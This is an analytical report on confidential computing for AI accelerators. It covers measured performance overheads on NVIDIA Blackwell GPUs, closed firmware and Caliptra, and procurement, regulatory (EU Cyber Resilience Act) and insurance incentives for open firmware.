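Certified firmware helps only customers who use the protections built on it, such as confidential computing, which most organisations are still testing. VentureBeat cites a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting it. The Consortium promotes the technology, and the survey wasn't limited to GPUs.

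### What confidential computing costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid measured how confidential computing affects speed on a server with eight Blackwell-generation NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran each workload once in a confidential virtual machine with the GPUs' confidential mode on and once with neither, using the same machine, disks and model files. Any difference in speed should therefore come from the protections, apart from ordinary variation between runs.

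Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its throughput, the number of tokens produced per second. Inference with stock software lost 30–40%, and training took 10–13% longer. The individual results vary more than these headline figures suggest:

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, modified software | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% in the worst |
| Four GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
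| Eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sets of runs |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| One GPU, stock software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, headline cases | 11–13% more time per step |
| Training on eight GPUs, dense model with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

A company would need about 103 protected GPUs to match the output of 100 unprotected ones if protection reduced each GPU's output by 3%, and about 154 if it reduced output by 35%.

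Whether a deployment is "well-configured" depends partly on the customer's traffic. When several GPUs share a model, they exchange a lot of encrypted data while reading a prompt, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. A chatbot that writes long replies therefore loses little performance, while a service that reads a message and returns a short verdict could lose 14% or more.

The headline training figure excludes the 8-bit result, where the performance loss was larger. Asad and Grunseid say this is because 8-bit arithmetic shortens each step, so encrypted communication takes up more of it. Their measurements don't fit that explanation, because unprotected steps took longer in 8-bit (14.5 seconds) than in 16-bit (13.95 seconds).

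### Why stock software loses a third of its speed

After each step of text generation, the server copies the new token from the GPU to the main processor. Serving software usually avoids a delay by starting the GPU's next step during the copy. In confidential mode, the copy goes through encrypted staging buffers, and the software has to wait for it to finish. With the serving program SGLang and an 8-billion-parameter model, the time per token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds.

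The remedy is to move the copying to a separate worker thread so that the main program can keep running. Serving programs didn't yet include this as standard, so Asad and Grunseid added it themselves. A 72-billion-parameter model then ran at almost full speed on one GPU.

The comparison before and after the repair is presented as using the same workload, but the 34–39% loss came from the much smaller model. A smaller model's steps are shorter, so a fixed delay slows it proportionally more. In another measurement, which is better evidence for the repair, the time per token fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, close to the unprotected speed. A customer who tries confidential computing with unmodified software could easily conclude that the hardware is too slow.

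### The cost of 181 commands

Asad and Grunseid also wrote a small program that imitates one step of text generation, in which the main processor sends the GPU 181 commands that each start a short calculation. A command takes 3.45 microseconds without confidential mode and 15.7 with it, because the processor then sends the command over an encrypted channel.

At 12 microseconds each, 181 commands should add 2,172 microseconds to a step. The measured time rose by 3,714 microseconds, from 2,644 to 6,358, so the commands account for about 58% of the increase. The paper doesn't itemise the other 1,542 microseconds.

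The paper describes 12 microseconds as a minimum and reports about 31 microseconds per command when eight GPUs run in confidential mode together. An average of 20.5 microseconds would account for the whole increase, but the paper doesn't report an average for this test. Copying the result back explains little of the increase, since it took only about 5 microseconds in a similar test.

Combining the commands removes nearly all of the slowdown, whatever its exact causes. NVIDIA's software can record a series of commands as a *CUDA graph*, which the processor starts with a single command. With the whole step in one graph, confidential mode increased the step's time by only 4%, from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds.

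Real serving programs can't always do this. The widely used program vLLM split each step at every layer of the model that uses attention, the operation that relates words to one another. That left about 185 commands per step. At 12 microseconds each, they would add 2.22 milliseconds, close to the measured delay of 2.28. Asad and Grunseid inferred the number of commands from that delay, so the match is less impressive than it seems.

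### Measurements from other groups

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing that confidential computing is fast. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* also advertises 98% of normal performance. Yin and Wang of Phala, another confidential-computing company, tested two other Blackwell machines and likewise traced the slowdown to the protected data path, not the GPU's calculations.

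The best independent comparison, *Confidential LLM Inference* from ETH Zurich, found that confidential mode reduced performance by 4–8% on the older H100. The loss shrank as the server handled more requests at once and as the inputs got longer. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on NVIDIA's H200. Confidential mode slows data transfers but leaves calculation time about the same, so the delay matters less when the GPU has more to calculate.

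These studies support an estimated loss of a few per cent for a busy, well-tuned server. They don't confirm the 1–3% figure for Blackwell, because they used different GPUs, models and software. A buyer should test with its own traffic and the serving software it will use.

### Running a protected server

Loading a model takes longer too. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, confidential mode slowed data copying to the GPU from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second, although another test reached about 10. At those speeds, loading 140 gigabytes of weights would take under 3 seconds without confidential mode and between 14 and 40 seconds with it. The delay hardly matters for a server that keeps one model loaded for weeks, but it matters more for a service that switches between models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* cites earlier work by Martinez Ibarra and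 colleagues that found slower switching.

Engineers also lose some of their tools. NVIDIA's profiler still runs but stops recording what happens inside the GPU. An ordinary timing function can return a negative duration because NVIDIA restricts precise timers. Serving software often times several versions of a calculation and picks the fastest, so unreliable timings may lead it to pick a slow one. Asad and Grunseid switched to a different clock to avoid this.

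Confidential computing makes faults harder to diagnose. After some tests, a GPU showed 100% utilisation but ran slowly until the machine was restarted. One early run seemed to show a 16% performance loss on a workload that actually lost 2%. An engineer can try to reproduce a fault in the developer mode, CC-DevTools, but shouldn't load a customer's private data there.

Confidential mode also blocks two shortcuts for moving data. One is *multicast*, in which the NVLink switches deliver a GPU's message to several others at once. Programs that use it need a slower substitute. The other lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Without it, data travelling between servers has to pass through both main processors, over the same slow encrypted path. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure this slowdown, so their results are of little use for predicting how models spread over many servers would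 perform. TDISP could restore the direct route once the GPU, the network card and their software all support it.

The software versions have to match as well. For eight protected Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA specifies a minimum driver and firmware version, two hypervisors, and different Ubuntu releases for AMD and Intel processors. The Intel version needs extra patches. NVIDIA's release notes for a later driver list Blackwell only with a single protected GPU and include about five pages of limitations.

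An operator who has finally found a working combination may hesitate to change it, even to install a security fix. The processor must also support TDX or SEV-SNP, so a company with older servers might have to replace them.

Attestation also makes customers depend on the verifier being available. If a key server requires an attestation result from NVIDIA's cloud verifier and that service is down, a machine that restarts can't get the key to decrypt its model. Machines that are already running keep running. A customer can reduce the risk with a local verifier and stored reference values, but then has to keep them up to date.

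### Why vendors keep firmware closed

NVIDIA doesn't appear to have explained publicly why the H100's security firmware is closed, so its reasons must partly be inferred. Firmware can show competitors how a chip schedules work, manages memory and recovers from faults. It also enforces product differences, such as the mining limit on the RTX 3060. Publishing the code could help owners find a flaw that lets them bypass the limit, though they still couldn't sign a version without it.

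A vendor may not have the right to publish everything in its chips, because large chips contain circuits and code from other companies under licences that usually forbid disclosure. For each licensed part, the vendor would have to renegotiate the licence, replace the part or leave it out of what it publishes. Leaving parts out would rule out a reproducible build.

Disclosed flaws are expensive for vendors, especially flaws in read-only code. A vendor therefore has a financial reason to describe an attack as old or out of scope, as AMD did with the Milan extraction, even if its engineers believe that description.

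Rewards for outside researchers can also be small. heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that Google paid $600 for a report of the attack that gives a GPU user control of the whole server, while a serious flaw in its Chrome browser can earn $43,000. heise online concludes that Google didn't consider the danger very high. The reward may also have been small because the flaws were in NVIDIA's cards and driver, which Google can't repair. NVIDIA responded that it might update its security advice.

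The largest customers can often get private access to firmware or to the results of a review. Vendors then face much less pressure to publish, because the buyers with the most influence already have what they need. Smaller customers have to rely on the vendor's description.

### Fitting Caliptra into a chip

A vendor can adopt Caliptra without publishing its own firmware, but free circuit designs still take work to integrate. Design & Reuse's *From Specification to Silicon*, an article by the chip-security company eMemory, describes four difficulties with version 2.1:

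- An attacker with an electron microscope can see which ordinary fuses have been burned, and so read the secrets stored in them.
- Caliptra needs a source of random numbers that meets a NIST standard, and a home-made source may be unstable or fail certification.
- The key that unscrambles the device secret is the same in every chip of a design.
- Fuses, random-number circuits and other parts from separate suppliers may have different interfaces, and engineers have to make them work together and test the result.

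eMemory says the last of these drastically increases cost and delay but gives no figures, and it sells a product meant to solve all four. The difficulties are plausible anyway, because Caliptra's specification leaves the physical parts to the chip maker.

eMemory's product derives a secret from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, so the factory doesn't have to write one in. It is a commercial product, and a buyer might find that an open root of trust rests on a secret from a block that outsiders can't inspect.

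### Yearly products and slower designs

NVIDIA now releases new data-centre products about once a year, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Rubin generation as the company's third with confidential computing. Designing such a chip takes several years, so teams work on a few generations at once and have to settle the security hardware long before the chip goes on sale.

A vendor that fixed its design in March 2025, a month before Caliptra 2.0 came out, would have built in a 1.x version, which leaves updates and recovery to other parts of the chip. A vendor that waited for 2.1 could have built in boot code 2.1.0, which turned out to have the permanent flaw that undermines attestation. Waiting for 2.1.2 would have avoided that flaw but might have meant missing a product generation.

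A vendor that ships an accelerator late can lose a year of sales, but few customers will refuse a chip because its root of trust is proprietary. If adding a new security block would delay the chip, the vendor will probably postpone the block.

### Why buyers have little leverage

A customer can demand published firmware only if it can credibly threaten to buy from another vendor. NVIDIA sells most of the accelerators available on the open market, and many AI programs depend on its CUDA software. Moving to another company's chips means rewriting and testing some of that code. When chips are scarce, a customer that refuses to buy also loses its place in the queue to a competitor.

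The customer who wants the protection often doesn't buy the chip. An AI lab that rents GPUs can choose between cloud companies, but if they all offer the same NVIDIA hardware, the firmware is the same everywhere.

Cloud companies are in a better position. *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) reports that Microsoft has turned to AMD for large systems, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design their own accelerators. A second supplier gives a buyer bargaining power. The buyer could use it to ask for open firmware, but may ask for lower prices and earlier delivery instead.

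### Joint purchasing

Caliptra began with pressure from large buyers. According to SemiAnalysis, Microsoft and Google wanted different roots of trust in the chips they used, and AMD brought them together on a single design, which let AMD build one block instead of two. Hemaprabhu Jayanna, AMD's director of product security, said the aim was consistency, not differentiation. This suggests that vendors are most willing to give up secrecy about parts that don't help them win sales.

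Microsoft wanted to stop Caliptra's design from splitting into incompatible versions. Its engineer Bryan Kelly also warned that managers tend to add features to successful security technology until it becomes bloated and weaker. The project therefore didn't allow vendors to run their own closed versions of the firmware.

In 2022, based on what engineers had told it, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require Caliptra in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they bought. The two companies planned to have it in their own chips in 2024. Their joint demand has clearly produced a shared design, but there is much weaker evidence that it has changed finished accelerators.

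Another joint requirement could still work well, especially if vendors can meet it without new silicon. Cloud companies could use their next contracts to ask for published reference values, a register list and a review of each firmware release. They would probably do this through the Open Compute Project, since competitors who privately agreed on which suppliers to refuse could breach competition law.

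### Government procurement

A government can require security features that commercial buyers don't insist on. The best precedent is FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. Federal agencies have to use validated modules to protect sensitive information, so companies that want to sell to them design products to pass validation.

Federal security rules have also affected servers used outside government. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* describes a new key-storage device designed to meet FIPS 140-3 Level 3 and built into every new server in its Azure cloud, including those that serve private customers. A similar rule for accelerators could have the same effect, because a cloud company would rather run one kind of server.

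FIPS 140 validation can take more than a year, and a change to a validated module may need further testing, so an agency may have to choose between a validated version and a corrected one. The standard also doesn't require vendors to publish source code. A procurement rule for firmware would therefore need a quick route for security fixes and an explicit requirement for public evidence.

Governments buy far fewer accelerators than cloud companies do. A vendor with more orders than it can fill might ignore one country's rule, but the rule would be harder to ignore if several governments shared it or applied it to the cloud services they rent.

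### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to almost any connected hardware or software that a company sells in the EU, whatever the buyer's bargaining power. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product.

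The Act doesn't mention AI accelerators by name, but its definition covers hardware that connects to another device or a network, including components sold separately. A GPU card or server sold in the EU should therefore fall under it. It is less clear whether the Act covers a chip such as Google's TPU, which a company may build for its own data centres and only rent out, because the company might never place the chip on the market in the legal sense.

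A product sold before December 2027 is exempt from most of the duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies it. But the reporting duty covers older products too, so NVIDIA would have to report attacks on the H100.

Several of the Act's requirements resemble those of a firmware standard. A product must protect its programs and settings from changes the user hasn't authorised, and it must go on sale without known exploitable flaws. Manufacturers must provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. They must also publish information about flaws once they have fixed them. For serious breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €200 billion, the maximum is €5 billion.

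The Act requires much less openness. The manufacturer has to prepare technical documents and show them to the authorities on request, but it can keep them from customers. It doesn't have to publish source code, make its builds reproducible or let customers run attestation without its servers.

The Act may not require outside testing either. It has stricter rules for certain "important" products, including processors and special-purpose chips with security functions. A manufacturer could argue that an accelerator falls outside this category because its core function is calculation, and then assess its own product. Even in the lower of the two "important" classes, a manufacturer can do its own assessment if it fully follows approved European standards. Those standards therefore matter a great deal, and a group that wants open firmware could try to influence them.

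A vendor that builds Caliptra into a chip must also check that block, like any outside component it uses, and report any flaws it finds to whoever maintains it. These duties might discourage a cautious vendor, but the work is shared because several companies are looking for flaws in the same design. Keysight already presents its Caliptra audits as preparation for the Act.

### Insurance

Insurers could charge less for servers with certified firmware, or refuse to cover those without it. Insurers have changed security habits before. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many began to ask for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

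Insurers can't easily estimate how often accelerator firmware is tampered with, or how much certification would reduce the risk, because there are no public cases of it.

Insurance policies may also exclude the losses that matter most. Many don't cover the lost value of stolen trade secrets, which would include model weights. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude certain large attacks by states, which are among the most likely attackers at this level. Insurance therefore looks like a weak incentive for now, though a well-documented attack with large losses could change that quickly.

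### Microsoft's Integrated HSM

Microsoft has opened part of its Integrated HSM without a rule requiring it to. A *hardware security module*, or HSM, is a tamper-resistant device that stores encryption keys and uses them internally, so other software never receives them. Companies usually reach an HSM over a network. Microsoft's sits inside the server, which removes the network delay and keeps a problem with one shared module from affecting many machines.

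Microsoft published the module's firmware in April 2026, along with a report from a review under the Open Compute Project's SAFE programme. It also said it planned to publish the driver and the rest of the software, and to start a group whose work would also cover the hardware. On 13 October, Russinovich and Dighe (2026) promoted the module as open-source technology in *Open-source Integrated HSM for hardware security*.

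Two days later, Microsoft, the chip company Marvell and the cloud provider Oracle announced a working group at the Open Compute Project. In their press release, reproduced in Design & Reuse's *Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle Establish OCP Working Group*, Russinovich describes a "fully open-source integrated HSM". The group's stated task is only to write an open specification, with a draft in October and version 1.0 to follow. Other companies could use a specification to build compatible modules, but customers would also need the chip design to check how Microsoft's own module works.

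Microsoft says it opened the module because regulated industries and governments want independent evidence that it is secure, and because a common design would reduce dependence on individual vendors' protocols. It also invites outsiders to contribute. Opening the module fits Microsoft's business of renting out servers. A rival that copies the module doesn't take away Microsoft's main product, and a bank or government that trusts the module may rent more servers.

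An accelerator vendor has more to lose by publishing firmware, because the chip is its product. But NVIDIA could publish the firmware of the H100's small security controllers, the FSP and SEC2, and keep the design of its compute circuits secret. Those controllers do work similar to a hardware security module's, such as checking signatures and handling keys, and customers don't choose a GPU for them. The GSP's resource manager would be harder to publish. It manages much of the chip, so its firmware probably contains more that NVIDIA wants to keep from competitors, but it is also among the firmware that auditors most need to read.
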